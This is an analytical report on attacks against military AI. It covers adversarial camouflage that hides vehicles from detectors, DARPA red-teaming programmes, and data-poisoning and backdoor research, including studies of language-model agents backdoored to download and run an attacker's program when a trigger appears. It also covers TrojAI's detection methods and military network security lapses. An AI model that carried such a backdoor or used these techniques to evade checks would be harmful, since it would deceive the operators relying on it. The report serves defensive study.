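On the roof, a random pattern caused 36 points of the 50-point fall. Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to their calculated patterns. The random roof pattern reduced confidence by 29% and the calculated one by 73%, which supports their view, but the detection scores for the roof do not. An unfamiliar object on top of a vehicle seems to cause much of the fall by itself, which makes Moore's remark about tyres more plausible.

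Woo and Lee also conclude that simulating fog, rain and snow while designing a pattern does not make the pattern more effective. The confidence results again support this, but the detection scores do not, since they were lower with the weather-trained patterns in all six comparisons. Simulated weather without any pattern reduced the detection score from 56 to 34.

### GARD's tools and SABER's tests

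The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2019), created the GARD programme to defend against such attacks. According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and researchers often tested them with simplistic measures. The programme set out to develop defences against broad categories of attack and a theory of why models are vulnerable.

DARPA's summary of GARD lists tools but does not state whether such broad defences are possible. One is Armory, a virtual test site where researchers can test defences against known attacks in different scenarios (DARPA, 2021). Another is APRICOT, a set of images for studying how well physical patches work in the real world. In March 2024 Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some to the Pentagon's AI office. But he also described stickers that might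 make a model miss an object or mistake a tank for a school bus. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

A newer DARPA programme, SABER, attacks complete systems to test how vulnerable they are. DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, said that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model, although an enemy can also attack the surroundings, the sensors and the data links.

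Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, sets out two exercises of nine months each. In the first, a team of attackers tries to slow down a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain. In the second, the attackers try to make a drone fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. The attackers' effectiveness is

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

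P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. With equal weights, an elaborate attack that halves the vehicle's speed (P = 0.5, T = 0.6, C = 0.7) scores about 1.7. A crude trick that also halves the speed, but has T and C of only 0.1, scores 4.3. Tyres would score very high on this measure if they work at all.

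DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the attackers must consider several sensors at once. The exercises will vary how much the attackers know about the system, from everything to almost nothing, and will examine how hard the attacks are to notice and how they affect the decisions of a person supervising the machine. Improving the defences is outside the programme's scope, but the attackers will share what they learn with the system's operators.

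Proposals were due in May 2025 and the programme lasts 24 months, so it can't finish before mid-2027. Any publication needs DARPA's approval, and much of the work is secret. Soldiers may therefore have to rely on assurances they can't examine, as the West Point cadets did when they heard that an adviser had been tested.

In the slides, Bastian also claims that operational testing of this kind "does not exist". But in late 2023 American, British and Australian researchers tested robotic ground vehicles in South Australia against simulated electronic, optical and navigation attacks, and a Pentagon official called the trial rigorous red teaming. Cooper (2024), in *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial*, gives no success rates. Bastian may mean that the Pentagon has no permanent team or standard procedure for such tests.

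### Doubts about their use in war

Researchers usually test these attacks where they control the data and know how the model works. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that the results may not show what would happen in a real operation. An enemy may not know the model, and the target may have several sensors and keep moving.

Knowing the target model helps an attacker, but less than one might expect. In simulation, Lou and colleagues designed their camouflage to deceive YOLOv3, then tested it on other models. It reduced the scores of four other standard detectors to below 0.06. Two larger and more recent models were affected much less, with scores falling from 0.90 to 0.74 and from 0.94 to 0.67. An army that adapts a common public detector therefore gives its enemy a good substitute to practise on. The enemy can also recover the actual model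 from a crashed drone if the manufacturer has left the model unprotected.

Combining sensors that measure different things makes deception harder. Paint that confuses an ordinary camera will not usually hide an engine's heat or change the shape that a laser scanner measures. SABER's ground vehicle has cameras, thermal sensors, radar and laser scanners. The cheap guidance kits on many Ukrainian drones have one camera and a small computer, so some of the most numerous AI-guided weapons lack this defence.

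A drone's movement gives its model more chances to recognise a vehicle, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that hides the vehicle in one will probably hide it in the next. If a pattern worked in 90% of frames and each frame were an independent trial, the vehicle would stay hidden through 30 frames only about 4% of the time. Because the frames are not independent, the actual chance is probably higher. The drone has to reach a noticeably different angle or distance before the model gets a substantially new view, and by then it may have flown past.

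These objections are strongest against carefully calculated patterns and weaker against crude changes such as tyres, tarpaulins and random patches, which need no knowledge of the model and can alter a vehicle's appearance from many angles. The evidence for crude deception is also thin, consisting largely of Moore's remark and one set of simulations. Still, a commander who has to choose what to prepare for first should probably start with crude changes.

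### Wrong answers with high confidence

A confident wrong answer gives an operator no warning to stop relying on the camera, as a blank screen would. In the worked example, the system assigns a 95% probability of "no aircraft" to the altered photograph of a bomber, and it might assign the same probability to a photograph of an empty runway.

Suppose an analyst checks every picture that the model gives a 20% to 80% probability of showing an aircraft. In 20 of 100 photographs of bombers, the enemy has put tyres on the aircraft. The model fails on all 20, but the consequences depend on the probability it gives them. If it is near 50%, the analyst looks at all 20, finds most of the bombers, and learns that something is interfering with recognition. If it is 5%, nobody looks, and the analyst continues to trust the model as much as before, which is now too much.

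Display software can also hide a detector's uncertainty from the operator. In the field measurements that Woo and Lee report, the patterns often left the detector with intermediate confidence. A display that shows only detections above a threshold would omit those vehicles, and the operator would see an empty street. Designers could mark weak detections as "possible vehicle", or look for suspicious changes from one frame to the next, as Woo and Lee suggest. Both would produce more false alarms.

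An operator who later discovers that the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence can't tell how many earlier answers were also wrong. He may then discount all its answers, including those about places where the enemy has changed nothing.

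## Poisoned training data

Tyres and printed patterns exploit weaknesses a model happens to have, but an enemy who can tamper with the training data can create a weakness he chooses, perhaps years before the model enters service. The camera, radio link and software may then all work as designed while the model gives the answer the enemy wants.

### Learning from false labels

Suppose engineers train a detector to tell tanks from lorries. They use 1,000 pictures of each, and a person has labelled every picture. For each picture, the model calculates a probability p that it shows a tank. The penalty is −ln p if the label is "tank" and −ln(1 − p) if the label is "lorry", and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total. If the model cannot tell n pictures apart and k of them have the label "tank", their combined penalty is

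−k·ln p − (n − k)·ln(1 − p)

If k of n similar pictures are labelled "tank", the training loss is smallest when the model assigns "tank" a probability of p = k/n. So the model learns the share of "tank" labels among similar pictures, whether or not those labels are true.

In label flipping, an attacker changes the labels of existing pictures. If he relabels 200 of the 1,000 tank pictures as lorries, the model will give a typical tank about an 80% probability of being a tank. To plant a backdoor, he leaves the existing labels alone and adds 50 pictures of tanks with a white square on the roof, all labelled "lorry".

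| | Honest data | 200 labels flipped | 50 marked tanks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked tanks labelled "tank" | 1,000 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Marked tanks labelled "tank" | No examples | No examples | 0 of 50 |
| Learned probability for an unmarked tank | Nearly 100% | About 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Learned probability for a marked tank | Nearly 100% | About 80% | Nearly 0% |

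With clean data, the square makes no difference because it does not help to predict any label. In the third case, it is the only thing that separates the 50 tanks mislabelled as lorries from the correctly labelled tanks, so training gives it great weight. The enemy can then paint squares on his tanks, and the detector will report lorries. A real model separates the groups less cleanly, so it might also label a few unmarked tanks as lorries.

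### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Engineers normally test a detector on pictures that they kept out of training. The result is

measured accuracy = (1 − s) × accuracy on unmarked pictures + s × accuracy on marked pictures

where s is the share of test pictures that show the marking. If no test picture shows it, s is zero and the backdoor has no effect on the score. A few marked pictures would hardly help. Suppose the detector is right about 95% of unmarked pictures and wrong about every marked one. Five marked pictures in a test of 10,000 lower the score from 95% to 94.95%, while chance in the choice of test pictures typically moves it by about 0.2 points.

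*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares label flipping and backdoor attacks on two standard collections of small pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Label flipping noticeably lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Backdoors worked on 97% to 100% of pictures with the trigger, yet accuracy on clean pictures changed by at most 1.2 percentage points for digits and fell by at most 3.3 for clothing. Testers might be suspicious of a 3.3-point fall, but only if they knew how an unpoisoned model would have scored.

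The test images may also come from the same corrupted collection as the training images. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) shows the effect on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of tanks and other military vehicles. The researchers left the vehicle in each image unchanged but added speckle to the background, with a different pattern for each type of vehicle. The model learned to rely on the background, scoring 99.86% on test images with the same speckle patterns and 82.18% on the original ones. A tester who used only the altered images would have thought the model almost perfect. Unlike a backdoor, this attack shows up as soon as someone tests the model on clean images from another source.

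*AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes backdoors that researchers have also planted in classifiers of satellite and aerial images, including one with a trigger too faint to see. Physical triggers matter more to an enemy who wants to mark real vehicles. *DETOUR* (2026) describes a backdoor in an object detector whose trigger is an ordinary mug. The attackers trained the model on images of the mug from several angles and at various sizes and positions, so that the trigger would work wherever the camera stood. That makes a painted square on a roof a plausible trigger, though a drone would see it from much farther away and perhaps through haze.

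A detector has to locate vehicles as well as classify them, so attacks designed for classifiers cannot be applied to it directly. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of poisoned detectors for military use, points out that thorough testing would expose a detector that always failed on one class of object. An attacker therefore has good reason to make the detector fail only when a trigger is present.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

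In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that a very large training set does not dilute the effect of poisoned data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), they trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

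A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no noticeable protection. If the pattern holds for still larger models, attackers will have more places to plant their documents and will need about the same effort.

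Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a harmless effect, because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, or whether 250 documents could produce more complicated behavior. A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. In another experiment, they poisoned the later training so that a model would comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

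A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor with a harmful action over the full course of training. They trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters on web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type innocently.

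With this trigger, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The average chance per attempt could be as low as 8%, but an agent in daily use makes many attempts. Without a trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. The largest model scored 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model.

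The 0.1% that Hu and colleagues used to produce the harmful action amounted to roughly 500,000 documents, about 2,000 times the number that Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also did a single run with only 2,500 documents and a weaker trigger, a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. In that run, the agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests. Hu and colleagues did not test the file-path trigger with fewer documents, so the number it needs is unknown.

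Later training sometimes helps. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, and a round of clean training on human preferences deactivated it. Hu and colleagues gave their agents the same kind of training, using preferences from the same public collection, but the success rate for the file path fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. The most likely reason is that the collection deals with harmful requests, so it corrected the first backdoor but contained nothing to correct the second. A developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot choose the training that would remove it.

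All these results concern language models, so they are no guide to how many pictures would corrupt a vehicle detector.

### What TrojAI found about detection

The TrojAI programme at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began work in 2020 on detecting backdoors, which it called trojans, in finished models. It published its results in January 2026. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe repeated contests in which research teams submitted detection programs. Evaluators ran each program on a mixture of clean and backdoored models that they kept hidden from the teams.

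Weight analysis, one of the two methods that did best, looks for unusual statistics in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has similar models, known to be clean or backdoored, for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are lost among billions of other parameters.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the answer to the trigger. For each class, such as "lorry", a program searches for a patch q that turns other pictures into that class:

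choose q to minimise (penalty for any answer other than "lorry" when q is in the picture) + λ × (size of q)

The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. If the smallest patch that works covers a fifth of the picture for most classes but only 1% for "lorry", that suggests somebody taught the model a shortcut. Trigger inversion was arguably the more successful method in the contests, but it takes a lot of computing.

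Clean models also contain shortcuts. If all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a model may treat grass as evidence of a cow. These weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, caused false alarms throughout the programme, and an enemy can exploit them much like planted ones.

People cannot always identify a backdoor's trigger by looking at the recovered version. For one competition, organisers planted 16 backdoors in an image classifier, and a TrojAI team used generative AI to make the recovered triggers easier to recognise. When survey participants chose from eight possible answers, 92% correctly identified a clownfish trigger, but only 3% identified an apple, which is worse than guessing.

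Detectors that succeeded in the contests did not always work on other backdoors. Most contest backdoors worked nearly every time, but an attacker who expects many chances can use a less reliable one. The four best language-model detectors had all told clean and backdoored models apart perfectly in the contest. When the evaluators tried them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their performance varied widely and in the worst case was about as good as guessing. In an earlier contest with smaller language models, less reliable backdoors had made detection only slightly harder.

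Engineers may find a backdoor and still be unable to remove it. Existing techniques weaken a backdoor, but nobody can be certain that the model is clean afterwards, and Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove one completely without harming normal performance. They also call large language models a "security crisis", because possible triggers include abstract ideas and the course of a conversation, which no search can cover. The programme largely excluded models with more than about seven billion parameters. An army therefore has a reasonable chance of finding a backdoor in a small vehicle detector, but a poor chance of finding one in the language model that summarises reports at headquarters.

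### Ways into a military model

Military developers often adapt a general model that another organisation trained on public data, so anyone who can write on the public internet might be able to poison it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined public discussion pages, where strangers can add text to other people's websites. They estimated how much of this text remains after developers collect and filter web pages for training, and concluded that poisoning training data this way is feasible. Some large image collections have a similar weakness because they are only lists of web addresses. Reese and colleagues warn that an attacker could take over addresses that have expired.

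Attackers can also tamper with a finished model on its way to the user. Reese and colleagues mention security researchers who found ways into two platforms that host models for many customers. Those researchers reported the flaws, but an intruder could have altered the models.

Contractors and labelling firms handle data that never appears in public. Souly and colleagues note that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply data for later training, though how feasible this is remains poorly studied. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors triggered by something already in the images, such as a red car. A dishonest labeller might be able to plant one just by mislabelling the images that contain the trigger. Developers' own staff can also do damage. The Chinese company ByteDance reportedly accused an intern of sabotaging a model's training.

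Central Command wanted quick retraining, but retraining on captured or battlefield data lets the enemy supply examples. If the enemy parks decoys where drones will photograph them, and a hurried analyst labels them as real, the next version of the model will learn from the decoys. The enemy needs no access to a computer to do this, but he cannot know which pictures the analysts will use, so the effect is hard for him to control.

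Prompt injection, through documents that a language model reads while in use, requires no access to its training.

### The case for closed military data

One objection is that armed forces do not train their most important models on the open internet. Jennifer Swanson, then in charge of software at the US Army's acquisition office, made this argument in 2024. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*, she called every commercial language model that learns from the internet "poisoned today", apparently including those that had merely absorbed misinformation. She said of the Army's own data, "I don't think our data is poisoned now." She proposed training models on verified military data inside a secure network.

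Poisoning seems impractical against a vehicle detector trained entirely on an army's own photographs. An enemy would have to recruit an insider or break into the network, and with that access might find more valuable things to steal. The enemy would also have to guess years ahead which data will end up in which model, and then put the chosen marking on its vehicles without the army noticing that marked vehicles go unreported. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study of a related threat, found that many attacks meant to hide objects from military AI were infeasible in practice because they required too much knowledge and impractical means of delivery.

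The argument is weaker for language models. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon now offers its staff commercial models through a platform called GenAI.mil. A secure network keeps outsiders away from such a model but doesn't undo any earlier poisoning of its training data. Further training on verified data may not undo it either, judging by the agents that Hu and colleagues trained on clean data.

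Curation does not guarantee clean data either. Because so few poisoned documents may be enough, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Hu and colleagues got their best results with documents in ordinary prose, which gave a filter little to detect. Swanson was less confident about checking than about secrecy. She said the Army had asked about a hundred companies how they built secure AI pipelines, and hardly any had an answer.

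No poisoning of a fielded military system has been publicly confirmed. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody was seeing hidden triggers in real use, and that most disclosed cases were academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. TrojAI's detectors had also found no coordinated attack among models in public collections. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but its four main cases are all civilian. They include a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to misbehave in 2016, a Russian-linked network that placed its material in several language editions of Wikipedia, and a study of how false medical data could lead a model to recommend the wrong dose of a blood thinner.

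The lack of publicly reported military cases is weak evidence that none exist. A well-made backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger, and an army that found one would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Poisoning an enemy's models

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published on the Lieber Institute at West Point's blog Articles of War, US Army lawyer Major Aaron Conti argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of adversaries such as China and Russia. In his example, an enemy's drones would misidentify American vehicles. He thinks the surest method is to use a compromised engineer on the other side, though it is also the riskiest.

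Conti bases his case for poisoning on Title 50 of the US Code, under which the president can approve covert action and must notify Congress. This would allow poisoning in peacetime. The law of armed conflict does not strictly apply then, but he would still follow its principles. Planners would target only military systems and design the trigger to work only in clearly defined military situations. He admits that poisoning can make errors more likely but cannot guarantee them.

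Conti also wants the enemy to lose trust in its own AI. Commanders who doubt their targeting software may hesitate or return to slower human methods. He argues that if they keep using it, they still suffer from its errors.

An attacker who wants to exploit a backdoor and also make the enemy distrust the model has conflicting aims. A backdoor does the most damage while the enemy trusts the model, so the attacker must keep it secret. To create distrust, the attacker has to let the enemy discover or at least suspect the poisoning, and the enemy will then look for it and perhaps replace the model. An attacker who wants only distrust may not need to poison anything. A credible rumour could make officers abandon a sound system, and their engineers could not fully reassure them because no test can prove that a model has not been poisoned.

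Conti acknowledges that retaliation is a serious risk for the United States because its armed forces rely on open, commercial and foreign data. He also thinks the enemy might blame Washington if a poisoned system killed civilians.

Samuel White of the National University of Singapore argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that international humanitarian law can deal with poisoning fairly well once a war has begun. Poisoning may count as an attack, with the usual duty to spare civilians, if the attacker can reasonably expect it to cause injury or damage. But it mostly happens before a war, when those rules do not yet apply, and harm that appears later does not bring the earlier act under them. Human rights law covers some cases, especially where harm to civilian systems is foreseeable, but leaves out much of the interference with military systems.

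White proposes to fill this gap with the Martens Clause, a principle in the laws of war that considerations of humanity still apply where no treaty does. On the orthodox view, the clause applies only in armed conflict. White wants to extend it to peacetime, or at least use it to show how poorly a strict division between war and peace fits such operations. He concedes that it supplies no precise rules and does not help identify or punish a culprit.

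The two lawyers differ most on whether an attacker can control where the poison spreads. Conti assumes in his safeguards that it stays in the targeted system. White replies that civilian and military users share and reuse datasets, so poison rarely stays in one place, and that removing it may be impossible. Both could be right about different methods. An agent inside a weapons laboratory might corrupt a single model, whereas poison in public data could reach hospitals, allies and the attacker's own armed forces.

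### Attack or malfunction

Suppose engineers discover that their detector ignores tanks with white squares on the roof. An enemy may have poisoned the training data to cause this. But perhaps many of the lorries in the training pictures came from one depot that paints white squares on its vehicles, and the model learned to associate the squares with lorries. The finished model may look much the same in both cases. Records of who supplied and labelled each picture, if they exist, could help the engineers determine the cause.

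*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study RAND Europe wrote for the British Foreign Office, examines how such uncertainty could affect relations between states. It covers all kinds of attack on military AI, including poisoning. The study finds that governments may struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction, and to identify the attacker. They could mistake a malfunction for sabotage and respond to it, or dismiss sabotage as a malfunction. The danger is greatest where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack on the conventional side could accidentally affect the nuclear side.

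RAND also finds that the perception that AI systems are vulnerable makes British defence less credible to enemies and allies. Even if Britain's targeting software is sound, an ally who suspects it is corrupt may hesitate to rely on it, and an enemy may be more willing to take risks. These findings come from an analysis of five scenarios, so they show how a crisis could go wrong but not how likely that is. RAND recommends that governments review serious incidents, prepare fallback options and set up channels for rivals to talk before they retaliate.

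Hershkovitz advises commanders and agencies to assume that some poisoning will occur, and to plan how to work when they lose confidence in a system. Human review is not always enough, because analysts and language models may have learned from the same sources. An analyst who checks a model's summary against a corrupted Wikipedia article will find that the two agree. Hershkovitz therefore wants exercises in which analysts receive plausible but unreliable AI output, to see what they do with it.

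## Unsecured links, soldiers' phones and the US Army's command network

Poisoning a model takes years and some luck, but an enemy who gets into a military network or a soldier's phone can read the data when he needs it and may be able to change it.

### Drone video for $26

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal revealed that militants in Iraq were capturing live video from American Predator drones with a $26 program (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009, *Insurgents Hack U.S. Drones*). According to the Los Angeles Times (2009), a Russian company had made the program, SkyGrabber, for downloading music, photos and video, and a captured insurgent's computer contained files of drone footage. HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says* reports that insurgents in Afghanistan also captured drone video, but officials told the Los Angeles Times that they did not believe this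 had happened there.

The Predator drones sent their video by satellite without encryption, so anyone with a suitable receiver could watch. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* objected to calling the interception hacking because the insurgents had not broken into anything.

De Luce (2009), in *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones*, relays a report that senior military officials had dismissed the risk in 2004. IPVM's *Hacking Military Video Surveillance Feeds* (2009), from a trade site on surveillance cameras, suggests that the US military left the video unencrypted because of practical difficulties more than simple incompetence. Encryption hides video from anyone without the key, including friendly troops, so an army that encrypts its drone video has to get keys to every unit that might need it and change them whenever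 it loses a receiver. By the time the story broke, the US military had encrypted the links in key areas and was working on others.

A senior defence official told reporters there was no evidence that the militants could jam the drones' signals or take control of the aircraft. The video had lost its confidentiality but not its integrity, so pilots were right to believe it. Even accurate video could still mislead a pilot, because fighters who saw their own street on the screen could stay indoors until the drone left.

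### Malware on soldiers' phones

*Infamous Chisel Malware Analysis Report* (2023), from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and British, Canadian, Australian, New Zealand and other American agencies, describes malicious software for Android devices. The software gave an intruder lasting access to an infected device through Tor, a network that hides the origin and destination of internet traffic. It periodically searched the device and sent out what it found, including information from apps specific to the Ukrainian military. The agencies attribute the campaign to Sandworm, a hacking group that their governments had already linked to Russian military intelligence.

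The agencies describe data theft, as with the drone video. But an intruder who controls a phone, unlike someone intercepting a broadcast, may also be able to change what it displays. A soldier who learns that his phone was infected therefore has to question whether the map on it is accurate, as well as what information was stolen.

### A rumour about an artillery app

In December 2016 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that Russian hackers had planted malware in an Android app for Ukrainian gunners. A Ukrainian officer had written the app to speed up the aiming of the D-30, a Soviet-designed howitzer. CrowdStrike thought the malware could have helped the Russians locate the guns, and said that Ukraine had lost more than 80% of its D-30s.

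CrowdStrike had based the percentage on data from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, which said the company had misused its figures. Ukraine's defence ministry denied both the losses and the hack. In March 2017 CrowdStrike reduced the figure to between 15% and 20%, but stood by its claim about the malware.

Armies lose guns in any war, so even the lower figure does not show that the app caused Ukraine to lose any howitzers. Establishing this would require comparing the losses of crews who had the infected version with those of crews who did not.

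A gunner who heard in December that the app had helped to destroy four-fifths of the army's D-30s had good reason to delete it and go back to slower methods. The correction came three months later and may not have reached him. Even if it did, he could not tell from it whether his own copy was clean. There seem to be no figures on how many gunners gave up the app, so the damage to their trust is plausible but unmeasured. An enemy who wanted gunners to distrust the app would have needed only to spread the story, and rumours of a poisoned model could work the same way.

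### One store of data for a whole division

A phone exposes one soldier's data, but the US Army is building a network that will connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through a common store of data. The network, called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), will replace separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace. In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, $99.6 million to build a prototype within 11 months for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. The team also included Microsoft and Palantir, a data-analysis firm.

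The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) divides the network into four layers. If a drone spots an enemy gun, the transport layer carries the report over radios and satellites, and the infrastructure layer supplies the servers that hold it. The data layer makes the report available to every program that needs it. In the application layer, one program shows the gun on a commander's map and another might prepare the order to fire at it. AI tools that sort and analyse reports use the same data.

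The new system's attraction is its speed. Anduril wrote on 30 September 2025 that soldiers had used its software to fire 26 missions with M777 howitzers, sending the data digitally "in seconds" while crews using the old system faced delays.

### The memo of 5 September 2025

Seven weeks after the Army announced the contract, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote an internal memo about its security. Pomerleau first reported the memo in Breaking Defense (*Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*), and Stone (2025) reported further details for Reuters (*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*).

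Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or duties. A commander looking at a plan of attack could not know who else had read it. If users could also edit what they opened, he could not know whether a target on his map came from an intelligence officer or from someone who should not have been adding targets.

Open access also makes each stolen password more valuable. Suppose each account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling into enemy hands during an operation, independently of the others. If n accounts can open the target list, the chance that the enemy gets at least one of them is

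1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Accounts that can open the target list | Chance that the enemy gets at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% |
| 500 | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

The soldiers are equally careful in all three rows. Only the number of accounts that can reach the list has changed.

The network kept no log of user activity, such as which account opened or changed an entry and when. If an officer notices that a bridge on the map is 300 metres out of place, a log will show which account moved it. Staff can then ask the account's owner about it and check everything else the account has changed. Without a log, they cannot tell a typing mistake from sabotage or find the other false entries. A commander must then either doubt the whole map or keep using it knowing that other entries may be false.

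A log records which account was used but not who used it, so an intruder with a stolen password appears under the owner's name.

Outside companies had supplied applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others had more than 200 flaws each that still needed assessment. These counts are only a rough measure of the danger, because many flaws found by a code scan are harmless or out of an attacker's reach, while a single serious one can be enough for an attack. Until someone checked an application, a commander could not know whether it displayed what the database contained. A corrupted map program, for example, can show a friendly platoon on the wrong side of a river even when the stored position is correct.

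Chiulli concluded that an adversary was likely enough to gain "persistent undetectable access" that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". "Undetectable" matters most to a commander, because the absence of alerts is then no evidence that the network is secure. With the detector from the earlier worked example, a commander who put the chance of an intruder at 10% would lower his estimate to about 1% if there was no alert. If nothing on the network could reveal the intruder, his estimate would stay at 10% even after a month without alerts.

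The memo also criticized "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight. It reported weaknesses but no break-in, and the published extracts don't indicate that anyone had altered the data. Every position on the screens may have been right, but the commander had no good reason to think so, and the soldiers firing howitzers in seconds could not see the weaknesses from their tablets.

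### "An outdated snapshot"

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot, not the current state of the program", and that the company had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's statement can be consistent with the memo, since a network built from secure components can still let every user see all its data.

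Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone on 3 October that many of the problems had taken only days or weeks to fix, and that he thought just one application still had vulnerabilities. dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* reports the Army's statement that its fixes allowed an exercise to go ahead "without delay" on 15 September, ten days after the memo.

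Garciga has a point about timing, because engineers can change a prototype far more cheaply than a network that 15 headquarters already use. A security office that writes blunt memos in the seventh week is doing its job. In its own statement, the Army spoke of putting "mitigations in place", which reduce a risk but may not eliminate it. The headline of Collins (2025), *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, goes further by saying the risks were resolved.

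Some of the flaws also take longer to fix than others. A programmer can often repair faulty code in a day. Restricting access takes longer, because someone has to decide who may see each kind of data and then label the data accordingly. The simplest method gives access by role, so that every intelligence officer can open all intelligence reports. A finer method, attribute-based access control, also uses details such as the officer's clearance and unit and the report's label. In GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, published later that October, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey said the Army still wanted to achieve this finer control and asked how the Army should tag its data. He was speaking about Army data in general, so the prototype may have been further along.

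These replies came from the Army, which was buying the network, and from the companies that built it, and none included a test result that an outsider could check. Garciga's remark to Stone concerned flaws in applications and did not settle whether the Army had also restricted access and started keeping logs.

### A common data layer

According to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*, the final defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2026 withheld half of the network's funding until the Army explained how it planned to buy, test, integrate and field the system.

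The Army was trying two versions of its command network, one from Anduril's team with the 4th Infantry Division and one from a team under Lockheed Martin with the 25th in Hawaii. On 22 June 2026 it announced that both divisions would use one common data layer, with Anduril in charge. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) names Palantir as a continuing partner and says that a third company, Raft, will keep registers of the available data and convert data between formats. Lockheed Martin still leads the work in Hawaii, but DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reports that it will now help to install Anduril's layer there.

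A single data layer gives security staff one system to examine, and both repairs and flaws can reach every division. An enemy who has studied the layer in one place also knows how it works in the others.

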